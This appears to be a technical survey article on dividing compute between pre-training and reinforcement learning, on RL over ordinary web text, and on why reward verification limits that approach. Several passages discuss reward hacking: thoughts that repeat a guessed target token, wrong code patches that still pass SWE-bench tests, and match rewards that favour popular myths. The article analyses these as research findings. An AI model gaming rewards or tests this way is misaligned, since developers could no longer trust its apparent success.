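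On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often made the model's most likely wrong move even more likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

Both effects can occur in the same position. In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, although a different wrong move also kept a substantial share.

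A model that gives a move a 4% probability will sometimes play it, but would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 16,000 attempts. The move-level results therefore fit either side of the dispute over whether RL adds abilities, depending on whether one counts moves or whole puzzles.

RL made the model better at some puzzles and more confident in wrong moves on others, which also explains why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stalled.

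RL also improved the reasoning traces, mainly by making them broader. The models considered more alternatives, proposed better moves and more often chose the best one they considered. They did not look further ahead and still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained it on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions, the first after 10 billion tokens. They then trained each version with SFT on worked solutions, followed by up to 3,000 steps of RL on 24,900 mathematics problems.

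Again, lower pre-training loss went with higher pass@1 after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew almost linearly with the logarithm of pre-training tokens. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess. But the team used only one model size and did not work out the best split, so there are no mathematics figures equivalent to the 20% and 28%.

### A model in which the RL share falls again

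The best RL share may not keep rising. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, replaced the language model with a system simple enough to describe with equations. It also has three stages:

1. **Pre-training.** A linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns which features of unlabelled data to keep. One-fifth of the input dimensions carry useful signal, and the rest carry weaker noise. With limited data, the network keeps some noise and loses some signal.
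2. **SFT.** A small classifier uses the compressed data to make six yes-or-no decisions in a row. It receives a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong (20% of them in the main calculation).
3. **RL.** The classifier does the same task but learns only from attempts in which all six decisions are right.

SFT therefore gives more frequent but less reliable feedback than RL. Under RL, a classifier that guesses at random earns a reward once in 64 attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time earns a reward on 53% of attempts. RL alone starts with a long plateau, which a little SFT shortens. Patel and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model with 1 billion parameters. Without SFT, its reward on school arithmetic stayed near zero at first, while versions first trained on up to 747 worked examples improved sooner.

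Later training cannot change the features that the autoencoder learned, so pre-training sets a floor on the error. If $\alpha$ is the number of pre-training examples per input dimension, the floor for large $\alpha$ is approximately

$$e_{\min} \approx \frac{\Delta\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\pi(1-\Delta)}\,\alpha^{-1/2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of dimensions that carry signal and $\Delta$ is the variance of the noise relative to the signal. With the values in the main calculation, $\rho$ = 0.2 and $\Delta$ = 0.1, the floor is about $0.032/\sqrt{\alpha}$. That is 0.8% at $\alpha$ = 16, and quadrupling the data halves it.

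Patel and colleagues then searched for the split that gave the highest final accuracy, subject to the budget

$$5M\alpha + T(\xi_{\text{SFT}} + \xi_{\text{RL}}) \le \tilde{B}$$

where $M$ is the number of pre-training updates, $T$ is now the number of decisions in an attempt, $\xi_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\xi_{\text{RL}}$ are the lengths of the two later stages, and $\tilde{B}$ is the budget in scaled units. Pre-training always received the largest share. The RL share rose with the budget at first and then fell. When the SFT labels were noisier, the best split moved from SFT towards RL.

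With pre-training held fixed, the best split gave SFT a larger share as the budget for the later stages grew. Patel and colleagues link this to their finding that longer SFT helps RL start and also lowers the error RL eventually reaches.

The large pre-training share is partly due to how the model counts compute. The autoencoder trains for 1,000 updates, each on the whole dataset, whereas the chess models trained on each game once. If 100 updates were enough, pre-training on the same data would take a tenth of the compute, and the best split could be quite different.

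### Why the two results disagree

According to both studies, pre-training should get most of the compute when the budget is small, and the RL share should rise as the budget grows. Their conclusions about larger budgets differ, largely because they represent diminishing returns differently.

In the chess law, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same gain, without limit, while pre-training stops helping once the loss reaches its floor, because $f$ stops rising there. This favours a growing RL share at large budgets. In the analytical model, however, pre-training sets a limit on accuracy, so eventually there are no errors left that RL can remove.

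A second toy model shows why this matters. Suppose that each stage leaves some error, and that this error shrinks as a power of the compute:

$$e = k_1 C_{\text{pre}}^{-p} + k_2 C_{\text{RL}}^{-q}$$

Setting the benefit of an extra FLOP equal in both stages, as before, gives

$$C_{\text{RL}} \propto C_{\text{pre}}^{(p+1)/(q+1)}$$

If $p$ = 0.5 and $q$ = 1, the error from too little RL shrinks faster than the error from too little pre-training, so ten times more pre-training calls for only 5.6 times more RL, and the RL share falls as the budget grows. With the two exponents swapped, ten times more pre-training calls for about 22 times more RL, and the RL share rises. In both cases, a growing budget shifts compute toward the stage whose error shrinks more slowly.

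The two studies may therefore describe different parts of one curve. The rise from 5% to 32% in the smallest chess model was measured and does not depend on the straight-line law. But it covers a limited range of budgets, and a peak could lie beyond that range. The range cannot be matched to the scaled budgets in the analytical model.

Shen and colleagues gave every model the same SFT, so extra compute could go only to pre-training or RL. The analytical model instead divides compute among pre-training, SFT and RL, so when the RL share falls, some of that compute may need to go to SFT rather than pre-training.

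### From small models to a frontier budget

Neither study gives a percentage that a frontier developer could adopt. The longest pre-training runs in the chess study used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Ord's figures for GPT-4 imply roughly a million times more, about 6 × 10²⁵, if every parameter is active for every token. Shen and colleagues warn that the trend may change at larger scales. They also note that chess has a tiny vocabulary and perfect verification, and needs no knowledge of the wider world. The analytical model is even less like a language model, since its layers are linear and its features stop changing after pre-training.

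The law's lack of a ceiling matters more at this scale. Over six more tenfold increases in compute, a straight line would predict RL gains that a real model might never achieve. Shen and colleagues therefore present the law as a local approximation.

A share measured in FLOPs can also differ greatly from a share of time or money. In the chess study, 2,000 steps of RL on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on one H200 chip or the equivalent. Even if every rollout had run to the length limit, the training would have used only about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly 1% of what the chip could theoretically perform in that time. Models this small generally use chips inefficiently, but RL has an added disadvantage because a model must generate its rollouts one token at a time, while pre-training can process a whole text at once. If RL got a third as many useful FLOPs from each chip-hour as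 pre-training, a 25% share of FLOPs would take 50% of the chip-hours.

Published shares don't always use the same unit. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. This percentage appears to be a ratio of GPU-hours and was probably lower in FLOPs, so it is not directly comparable with the 20% to 28% from the chess law.

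The best split depends on what the developer wants to improve, even within the RL stage. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares runs that divide the same budget differently between generating rollouts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. It finds that the best division changes with model size, reward type and the target the researchers measure.

In chess, switching the metric from pass@1 to pass@16 was alone enough to change which stage deserved more compute. A developer whose users ask a question once and rely on the answer would give more compute to RL. A developer that plans to generate many candidate proofs and check them all might do better with more pre-training, as might one whose users mostly want things that no verifier can score.

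## Can reinforcement learning be run on ordinary web text?

Most documents contain no answer for a verifier to check, but a model's prediction of the next words can be compared with the actual text. Several teams have used this to turn text into RL tasks. The training program hides the next piece of a document, the model writes out reasoning about what might follow, and the reward depends on how well the model then predicts the hidden piece.

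Pre-training on the sentence "Seven boxes of eight eggs hold 56 eggs" makes "56" more probable after "hold". In the RL version, the model might first write that seven times eight is 56, and the update reinforces that thought because it led to the right token. Writers usually leave such steps out, and the RL version is meant to teach the model to reconstruct them.

Without the reasoning, this kind of RL would add almost nothing to pre-training. Suppose the model simply samples a token $a$ from its distribution $p$ and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the true token $x$. The average update is

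$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=x]\,\nabla\log p(a)\big] = p(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)$$

If a model predicts the next token $x$ without thinking first and gets a reward of 1 for being correct, the expected RL update is $p(x)\nabla\log p(x)$. This points in the same direction as the pre-training update, $\nabla\log p(x)$, but gives less weight to surprising tokens. A reward of $1/p(x)$ would make the two identical, so anything really new in RL on web text has to come from the thoughts the model generates before predicting. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) builds on this connection, treating the ordinary pre-training loss as a form of RL reward that developers can reshape.

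### Quiet-STaR: a thought after every token

An early version of the idea came from Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*. Their previous method, STaR, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer to a set question. *Quiet-STaR* extends this to any text:

1. The model generates a thought after every token in a passage. An attention mask, which controls what each token can draw on, lets it extend all the thoughts at once without mixing them up.
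2. A small added network decides how far to trust the prediction made with the thought over the one made without it. This limits the damage early in training, when the thoughts are unhelpful.
3. The program measures how probable the next few true tokens are after each thought. A thought's reward is the log-probability it gives them, minus the log of the average probability across thoughts at the same place.

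Quiet-STaR continued training Mistral 7B, an already pre-trained model, on mathematical and general web pages. Without training on either test, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The gains were larger when the model generated longer thoughts.

A thought can help a model predict text by spreading a hard calculation over several easier steps. Zelikman and colleagues point out that it could not help a perfect predictor, because it contains no information beyond the preceding text.

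### Reinforcement Pre-Training: matching the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), replaced the probability-based reward with a plain match. Their method works as follows:

1. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the text and measures how uncertain it is about each next token. The program discards the positions where the next token is easy to predict.
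2. At each remaining position, the main model writes eight rollouts, each ending in a prediction.
3. A prediction earns 1 if it exactly matches the text that follows, and 0 otherwise. It may be longer than one token, but it has to end where a token ends.
4. GRPO updates the model.

The starting model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The training text came from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, rather than from ordinary web pages. The main run took 1,000 steps with 256 positions each, or about 256,000 predictions in total.

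The team tested next-token accuracy on 200 held-out OmniMATH samples, using three increasingly strict thresholds for difficulty:

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Before RPT, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before RPT training, the model predicted the next token far less accurately when it reasoned first than when it predicted directly. Most of the improvement from RPT made up for this loss, and the net gain over direct prediction was three to four points. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it predicts one.

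The benefit extended beyond predicting text. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, two broad multiple-choice tests. On 200 mathematics problems, it rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, but this gain is uncertain because a score from one pass through 200 such problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

The main control was further next-token training on the same text, which cut the mathematics score to 10.7%. This suggests that such training can damage a model that has learned to reason, but the control used a different amount of compute from RPT. A more informative control would have been ordinary RLVR on the same competition problems, many of which have answers that a program can check.

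### Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data: predicting a sentence

In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model predict whole sentences, because a single token may be only a comma or half a word. They wanted the model to learn more from existing documents, since compute is growing faster than the supply of good text.

Training alternates between predicting the next sentence from the beginning of a document and filling in a missing sentence from the text on both sides. The model writes eight rollouts for each prompt and is again updated with GRPO.

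A second language model gives the prediction a reward of 1 if it means the same as the original and 0 if it doesn't, because requiring an exact match would reject correct predictions that are worded differently. The reward is therefore only as reliable as that model's judgments.

The first version of this reward was too strict because it required the prediction to match the content of the next sentence exactly, and sentences differ greatly in how much they contain. Suppose a solution continues "Subtract 3 from both sides. This gives x = 4." A model that correctly predicts both steps at once fails because its prediction goes past the first sentence.

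Li and colleagues fixed this by showing the judge several of the sentences that follow and accepting any prediction that matches their beginning. The model then wrote longer responses, and its mathematics scores improved. The relaxed rule still compares each prediction with one recorded continuation, although most texts could reasonably continue in many ways. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises this objection to the whole approach.

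The starting models were Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a Llama base model with 3 billion. All three were first given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) so they could follow the instructions. The data combined filtered text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations with selected mathematics questions and answers, so the results do not isolate the effect of ordinary text.

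On MMLU-Pro, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 59.7% after SFT to 64.8%, and the 8-billion one from 64.9% to 68.3%. The smaller Qwen model's results on the 2024 AIME allow a comparison with RLVR:

| Training after pre-training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.6% | 40.3% |
| SFT, then RL on text | 27.2% | 45.3% |
| SFT, then RLVR | 27.6% | 49.8% |
| SFT, RL on text, then RLVR | 29.9% | 53.5% |

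RL on text almost matched RLVR at pass@1, and using both was better than using either alone. But the model that received both also had more training, and Li and colleagues did not include a baseline with equal compute.

### RLP: rewarding a more probable answer

A match reward treats a near miss like a wild guess. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper led by NVIDIA researchers, returned to a graded reward. It measures how much a thought $c$ improves the prediction of the true next token $x_t$:

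$$r(c) = \log \frac{P_{\text{with } c}(x_t)}{P_{\text{without}}(x_t)}$$

The reward is the base-2 log of the ratio of two probabilities for the true token. The numerator comes from the current model after it has written a thought, and the denominator comes from a slightly older copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If the older copy gives the true token a probability of 0.10 and the thought raises this to 0.40, the probability is four times higher, so the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

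| Probability without the thought | With the thought | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +2.00 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | +1.00 bit |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.00 bit |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.14 bits |

The last row shows why RLP doesn't need a second model to filter out easy tokens. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.90, no thought before it can receive a large reward.

Each training step has three parts:

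1. The program picks one random position in each of 512 documents.
2. The model writes 16 thoughts per position, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
3. The program compares each thought's reward with the group average, as GRPO does, and updates the model. The update works only through the thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token loss.

Suppose the model samples a group of four thoughts, and the probability of the correct next token, initially 0.10, becomes 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 after them. Their rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1 bits, so all four receive different updates. If the model instead sampled one token after each thought and was rewarded only when that token was correct, all four would fail 41% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from the group.

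After each step, the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model. The reward would shrink towards zero if the copy always matched the current model, and the comparison would become too easy if the copy never changed. The average reward over the text equals the reduction in prediction loss relative to the copy.

Dong and colleagues had warned that a reward like Quiet-STaR's encourages a shortcut in which the thought repeats the target token. The model generates the thought without access to that token, but it can guess the token, and repeating the guess in the thought makes it more probable. Under a logarithmic reward, a blind guess should lose on average. Say two tokens are equally likely, and a guess raises the probability of one to 0.9 and lowers the other's to 0.1. A correct guess gains 0.85 bits and a wrong one loses 2.32, for an average loss of 0.74 bits. Unlike RLP, Quiet-STaR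 discarded negative rewards to keep training stable, which removed this penalty and may explain the weakness.

### How well RLP compares at equal compute

RLP also began with trained models. The main one, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had already been trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried several kinds of text, including worked mathematics, academic papers and web pages. They describe the web set as question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but one sample they print is a plain news story.

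Unlike the other two papers, *RLP* includes a baseline with roughly matched compute. Scores are averages over mathematics and science tests:

| Further training | Text read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% |
| Next-token prediction | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Next-token prediction, matched compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP, same source of text | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |
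| RLP, web text | 170 million tokens | 42.1% |

The second row is a weak control because next-token training used batches of 6 million tokens, so 170 million tokens gave the model only about 28 updates, compared with 200 for RLP. The third row is a better test, with about 1,000 updates, and RLP still scores more than five points higher.

The compute match is approximate because it treats each token in a rollout as one token of ordinary training, which takes $6N$ FLOPs for a model with $N$ parameters. Hatamizadeh and colleagues think this favors the baseline, because generating a token takes only $2N$. But RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, which brings the total to $8N$ per token, so the baseline should have had about 8 billion tokens. Another 2 billion would probably not close the gap, since going from 170 million to 6 billion added only three points.

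The largest gain came from a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The team took a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and trained it with RLP on another 250 million. It averaged 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for the same model after ordinary pre-training on the full 20 trillion. After both versions went through the same SFT and RLVR, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the first gain was therefore probably something the model would learn in post-training anyway, such as how to set out an answer. Post-training alone raised the ordinary version's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54% to 74%.

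The earliest checkpoint the team tried had seen 4 trillion tokens, a fifth of the full amount. With 1 billion tokens of RLP, its average score rose from 12.1% to 24.1%. A little over three-quarters of that gain came from mathematics and the rest from science. So the method can work long before pre-training ends, though 4 trillion tokens is still a thousand times the amount of pre-training after which Bansal and colleagues first saw RL improve school arithmetic.

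### What each predicted token costs

Pre-training learns from every position in a document in a single pass, whereas RL has to generate separate thoughts for each position it uses. If the model writes eight thoughts of 500 tokens each, it generates 4,000 tokens to learn from a single position.

The difference in compute is even larger. At $8N$ FLOPs per thought token, one target takes $32{,}000N$ FLOPs, about 5,300 times the $6N$ it takes in pre-training. Rereading the document adds more.

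Applying this RL to all 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's pre-training run would require the model to generate 5.9 × 10¹⁶ tokens, and training would take about 5,300 times as much compute as the original run. A developer who used as much compute for this RL as for pre-training could cover about 2.8 billion tokens, or one in 5,300.

The published recipes use more compute than this example. RLP allows 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or 32,768 generated tokens per target, so the team used only one position per document. Its runs processed 170 million tokens of text but used only 102,400 of them as targets. An RLP step took 12.5 seconds, while an SFT step with the same number of documents took 5.5, even though SFT can learn from many tokens in each document.

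Shorter thoughts are an obvious way to save compute, but they did not work here. Before RLP, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% on the tests used for this comparison. The limit on thought length changed the result drastically:

| Longest thought allowed | Average score after RLP |
|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.5% |
| 512 tokens | 24.7% |
| 1,024 tokens | 38.9% |
| 2,048 tokens | 42.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 42.2% |

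When thoughts were limited to 512 tokens or fewer, RLP made the model worse, probably because the model learned to cut its reasoning short on the tests as well. The 500-token thoughts in the cost example may therefore be too short for this recipe.

Predicting longer pieces of text reduces the compute needed per token. If eight 500-token rollouts predict a 25-token sentence, the model generates 160 tokens for each token of text, and the compute is about 210 times that of pre-training. Even with this large reduction, training on a whole corpus would take far too much compute.

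RL of this kind therefore cannot replace pre-training for learning facts from trillions of tokens. It can give a trained model practice in reasoning on a small sample of text, and the choice of sample matters a great deal.

### Choosing what to predict

RPT chose the tokens that a small model was least certain how to predict. *PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on raw Wikipedia text, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with no SFT. Training collapsed as the model's attempts at each token soon became either all right or all wrong, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Choosing tokens at random worked better.

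The likely reason is that reasoning can resolve a model's uncertainty more often in some texts than in others. An uncertain token in a worked mathematics solution is often the result of a step that the model can work out, whereas in an encyclopedia article it may be a name, a date or a typing error that no reasoning could recover.

Choosing tokens at random has the opposite problem, because many tokens can be predicted without reasoning. One example in *PretrainZero* hides the word "stakes" in a passage about a racehorse that won seventeen additional stakes events. The model trained on random targets filled in the word without giving any reasons.

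Xing and colleagues therefore trained the model to choose its own targets:

1. The model reads a paragraph and proposes a word or phrase to hide. It makes eight proposals for each of 32 paragraphs.
2. The same model then tries eight times to recover each hidden phrase from the text on both sides.
3. An attempt earns 1 for an exact match. A proposal earns the fraction of attempts that failed, unless they all failed, in which case it earns 0.

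Proposing a phrase earns no reward if the model always recovers it or never does. Proposing one that it recovers once in eight attempts earns the most, 0.875. As the model improves, it has to find harder phrases to earn the same reward.

After 2,000 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model's average over general and mathematical tests rose from 32.4% to 39.6%, compared with 35.4% for random targets. A 30-billion-parameter model rose from 38.9% to 43.6%. Training on mathematical text worked no better than training on Wikipedia, and gave lower scores on MMLU-Pro.

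The comparison with ordinary next-token training is less useful. Continued training on the same Wikipedia text cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average score to 15.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score from 59.2% to 11.5%, which is close to random guessing. A drop this large suggests that the model could no longer present an answer, so the baseline is of little use for comparing how efficiently the two methods use compute.

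Hatamizadeh and colleagues also re-ran RPT on the 1.7-billion-parameter base model. On OmniMATH, RPT raised the average from about 34% to 41.7%, so it does not strictly need a model that already reasons well. RLP scored 43.4%. On a broader mix of text, with the same number of target tokens for both methods, RPT scored 35.7% and RLP 42.9%. RPT had far more targets per document in the first test, so the change of text may not explain all of RPT's drop.

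In both teams' re-tests, RPT did better on competition mathematics than on more varied text. But each team was promoting its own method, so it had less reason to tune RPT carefully.

### How much of the gain survives later RL

A developer would normally follow any of these methods with RLVR. What matters, then, is how far ahead the model remains once a control model has had the same RLVR. (The two RLP rows also include SFT in the later training.)

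| Method and starting model | Test | Lead before later training | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14 billion parameters | 200 mathematics problems | 5.1 points | 5.6 points |
| Sentence prediction, 4 billion | 2024 AIME | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| RLP, 1.7 billion | Mathematics and science | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| RLP, 12 billion | Mathematics and science | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| *PretrainZero*, 4 billion | General and mathematical tests | 7.3 | 2.6 |

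The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differ. In four of the five, the lead shrank by at least 40% after the later RLVR. RPT is the exception, but its later RLVR used only 256 training problems and raised the control model's score by only 1.5 points.

Even the remaining lead may overstate the benefit of these methods, because the models trained on text had more RL in total. The *PretrainZero* model had 2,000 steps on Wikipedia followed by 400 steps of RLVR, while its control had only the 400 steps of RLVR. None of these experiments gave the control the same extra compute for more RLVR, so it is hard to tell whether RL on text is a good use of compute while checkable problems are still available. The value of RL on text should be clearest once those problems have run out.

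### Cheaper thoughts and earlier starts

Later work has tried to reduce the number of thought tokens generated. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) shortens the thoughts in stages until the model predicts without them. *LoopRPT* (2026) uses a model that passes its internal state through the same layers up to four times, so it can do extra computation without generating thought tokens. The 2.6-billion-parameter model improved from 81.8% to 85.4% on GSM8K, and it needed an average of 2.3 passes instead of 3.5 on the next-token task.

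*REER-PT* (2026) searches for useful thoughts before training rather than during it. These are short explanations, each inserted into a document only if it makes the following text easier to predict. The model then trains on the expanded documents in the usual way, without rollouts or rewards.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses a different reward. The model generates several tokens and is rewarded if its internal representations of them resemble those of the true continuation, even when the words differ.

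The experiments on Quiet-STaR, RPT, sentence prediction, RLP and *PretrainZero* all started from trained models. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) comes closest to starting from random parameters. It reset the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it from scratch. In this experiment, the model continues a document for 128 tokens without writing any thoughts. A stronger, fully trained model compares its attempts with the original text and with an improved rewrite, and training then favours the best of these versions over the worst.

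This takes much less compute per token of text, because every generated token is part of a continuation. But the judge requires additional compute, since in the safety experiments it assessed each attempt five times for safety and five times for quality. Compared with ordinary pre-training from scratch, the method raised the win rate of the model's continuations on quality by 31.1 percentage points and improved safety by a relative 14.4%.

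The run still began with the model imitating text that others wrote, rather than with RL in the usual sense. Training relies at first on the original text and the rewrites, because a new model's own continuations are too poor to earn rewards until it has learned to write.

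## Why does the need for verification limit this shift?

Even with unlimited compute, RL on pre-training text would need a good reward. RL strengthens whatever the verifier accepts, so it helps only when the verifier accepts what the developer wants. Verifiers for school arithmetic nearly always do, but for most of what people write, no program can distinguish a good continuation from a bad one. Comparing the model's output with the original text is an imperfect substitute.

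### What a useful verifier needs

In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In *Verifiability*, also from 2025, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that programmers of older software could automate whatever they could specify step by step, whereas AI can learn whatever it can practise. Practice requires an environment in which the model can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

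Together with the RL results described earlier, these essays suggest four conditions:

1. **A definite standard of success.** People have to agree on what counts as a good answer.
2. **A cheap check.** R1-Zero's training involved more than five million rollouts. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to mark them.
3. **Resistance to exploitation.** Wei requires the check to track quality closely. For RL, it must also do so for the unusual outputs that the model learns to produce during training.
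4. **Tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.** Otherwise GRPO has nothing to learn from.

The last condition depends on the model as well as the task. Wei's own list instead includes a graded reward, which can help when every attempt fails.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers seldom build benchmarks they cannot score, so benchmarks would rarely show progress on unverifiable tasks, whether it was fast or slow. This makes the evidence weaker than it looks, and the argument from how RL works is stronger.

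### Four documents

Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, for example by supplying an answer key or a set of test cases. How far this helps depends on the document:

| Document | What a program could reward | What the reward would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A solved equation | The right final value | Whether the steps are valid |
| A function with tests | Passing the tests | Inputs the tests leave out, and readability |
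| A paragraph of history | The right names and dates | Whether the explanation is sound and the emphasis fair |
| A short story | Length, punctuation and other surface features | Whether the story is any good |

A program can check the answer x = 4 to the equation 3x + 5 = 17 by substituting 4 for x, without an answer key. Any recent model would solve this problem every time, though, so it fails the fourth condition. Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but that they reject 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers.

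Tests for code tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. If the tests for a sorting function never include a repeated number, a program that deletes repeats will pass. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

The history paragraph might explain that the French harvest of 1788 failed, that bread prices rose, and that hunger helped bring Parisians into the streets in July 1789. A program could hide "1788" and reward the model for supplying it, but this mainly tests memory. The paragraph's main point is that hunger helped cause the unrest, and that claim is much harder to mark. Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A paragraph with every fact right can also mislead by what it omits.

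There is no agreed standard for judging a story. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) lists originality, emotional resonance and narrative coherence as criteria, which are all matters of judgement. A program can count surface features, but they may have little to do with quality. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), adding rewards for features such as sentence length and semicolon use brought a model's writing closer to human habits, but its score from an AI judge of writing stayed at 8.2, compared with 10 for human writers.

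### Many good continuations

RL on text has no separate answer key, so it rewards the model for matching the original document, which contains only one author's version. A story that opens with a knock at the door could continue well in thousands of ways, and the model would earn no reward for nearly all of them.

A match reward also favours common continuations over true ones. Let $q(a)$ be the share of writers who would continue a passage with $a$, and let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model does. The average reward is

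$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$$

This is highest when the model always chooses the most common continuation. Suppose 60% of writers would repeat a popular myth at this point and 40% would give the correct account:

| Model's behaviour | Average match reward |
|---|---|
| Always gives the correct account | 0.40 |
| Copies the 60–40 mixture | 0.52 |
| Always repeats the myth | 0.60 |

Ordinary pre-training loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $q$, so a pre-trained model would still give the correct account 40% of the time. Match-based RL would push that share towards zero. A log-probability reward, such as RLP's, preserves the mixture but does not favour the correct account either.

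This hardly matters in the solved equation, because the mathematics determines the answer and most authors get it right. Matching therefore works best on text whose continuation is close to a checkable answer. *PretrainZero*'s good results on Wikipedia fit this explanation, since it looked for phrases that the model could sometimes recover from the text before and after them.

Dong and colleagues argue that exact matching minimises reward hacking because there is no learned reward model to exploit. A model can't earn the reward with a token that differs from the target, but the target text may itself be false, so exact matching can still reward false statements.

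Likelihood can still be a useful guide to quality. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) rewarded a model's reasoning for making a story's actual next chapter more probable. People had a 64.7% probability of preferring the resulting chapters to those the model wrote with untrained reasoning, and the gain in probability correlated with their judgements. The reward probably worked because the original authors wrote better than the model, so moving towards their text improved its writing. The same reward would be less useful for choosing between two equally skilled chapters, or for training a model to write better than its sources.

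### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) disputes the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. It gives the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model that sees 8,633 has to factorise it to predict what follows. Similarly, a scientist writes up results after seeing them, while a model has to predict them from the earlier parts of the paper.

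Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being human. Commenters on the post objected that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done, since predicting text passably is easy but no one can do it almost perfectly. This objection does not apply to the more modest claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

That is a good reply to the claim that human text caps a model's skill, but it does not address the many-continuations argument, which is about which outputs are rewarded. Yudkowsky points out that a predictor has to anticipate human errors, but a model that does this very well is still rewarded for producing the error. Further training could perhaps redirect that skill towards the truth, but it would need a different reward.

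The prime numbers also show how little text of this kind RL can use. If the primes have hundreds of digits, the model never succeeds, so it learns nothing. If they are short, the line is an ordinary checkable problem, and a developer could generate millions like it without searching the web.

### When half the rewarded answers are wrong

A task can have a definite answer and still lack a reliable verifier. Suppose a model solves 5% of its tasks, and the verifier misjudges 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are correct, and the verifier rewards 47.5 of these on average. It also rewards 5% of the 950 wrong ones, which is again 47.5. Half of the rewarded answers are therefore wrong, even though the verifier is right 95% of the time.

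| Model's true success rate | Correct answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Wrong answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

The same verifier is thus much less trustworthy on hard problems, where a developer has most to gain from RL.

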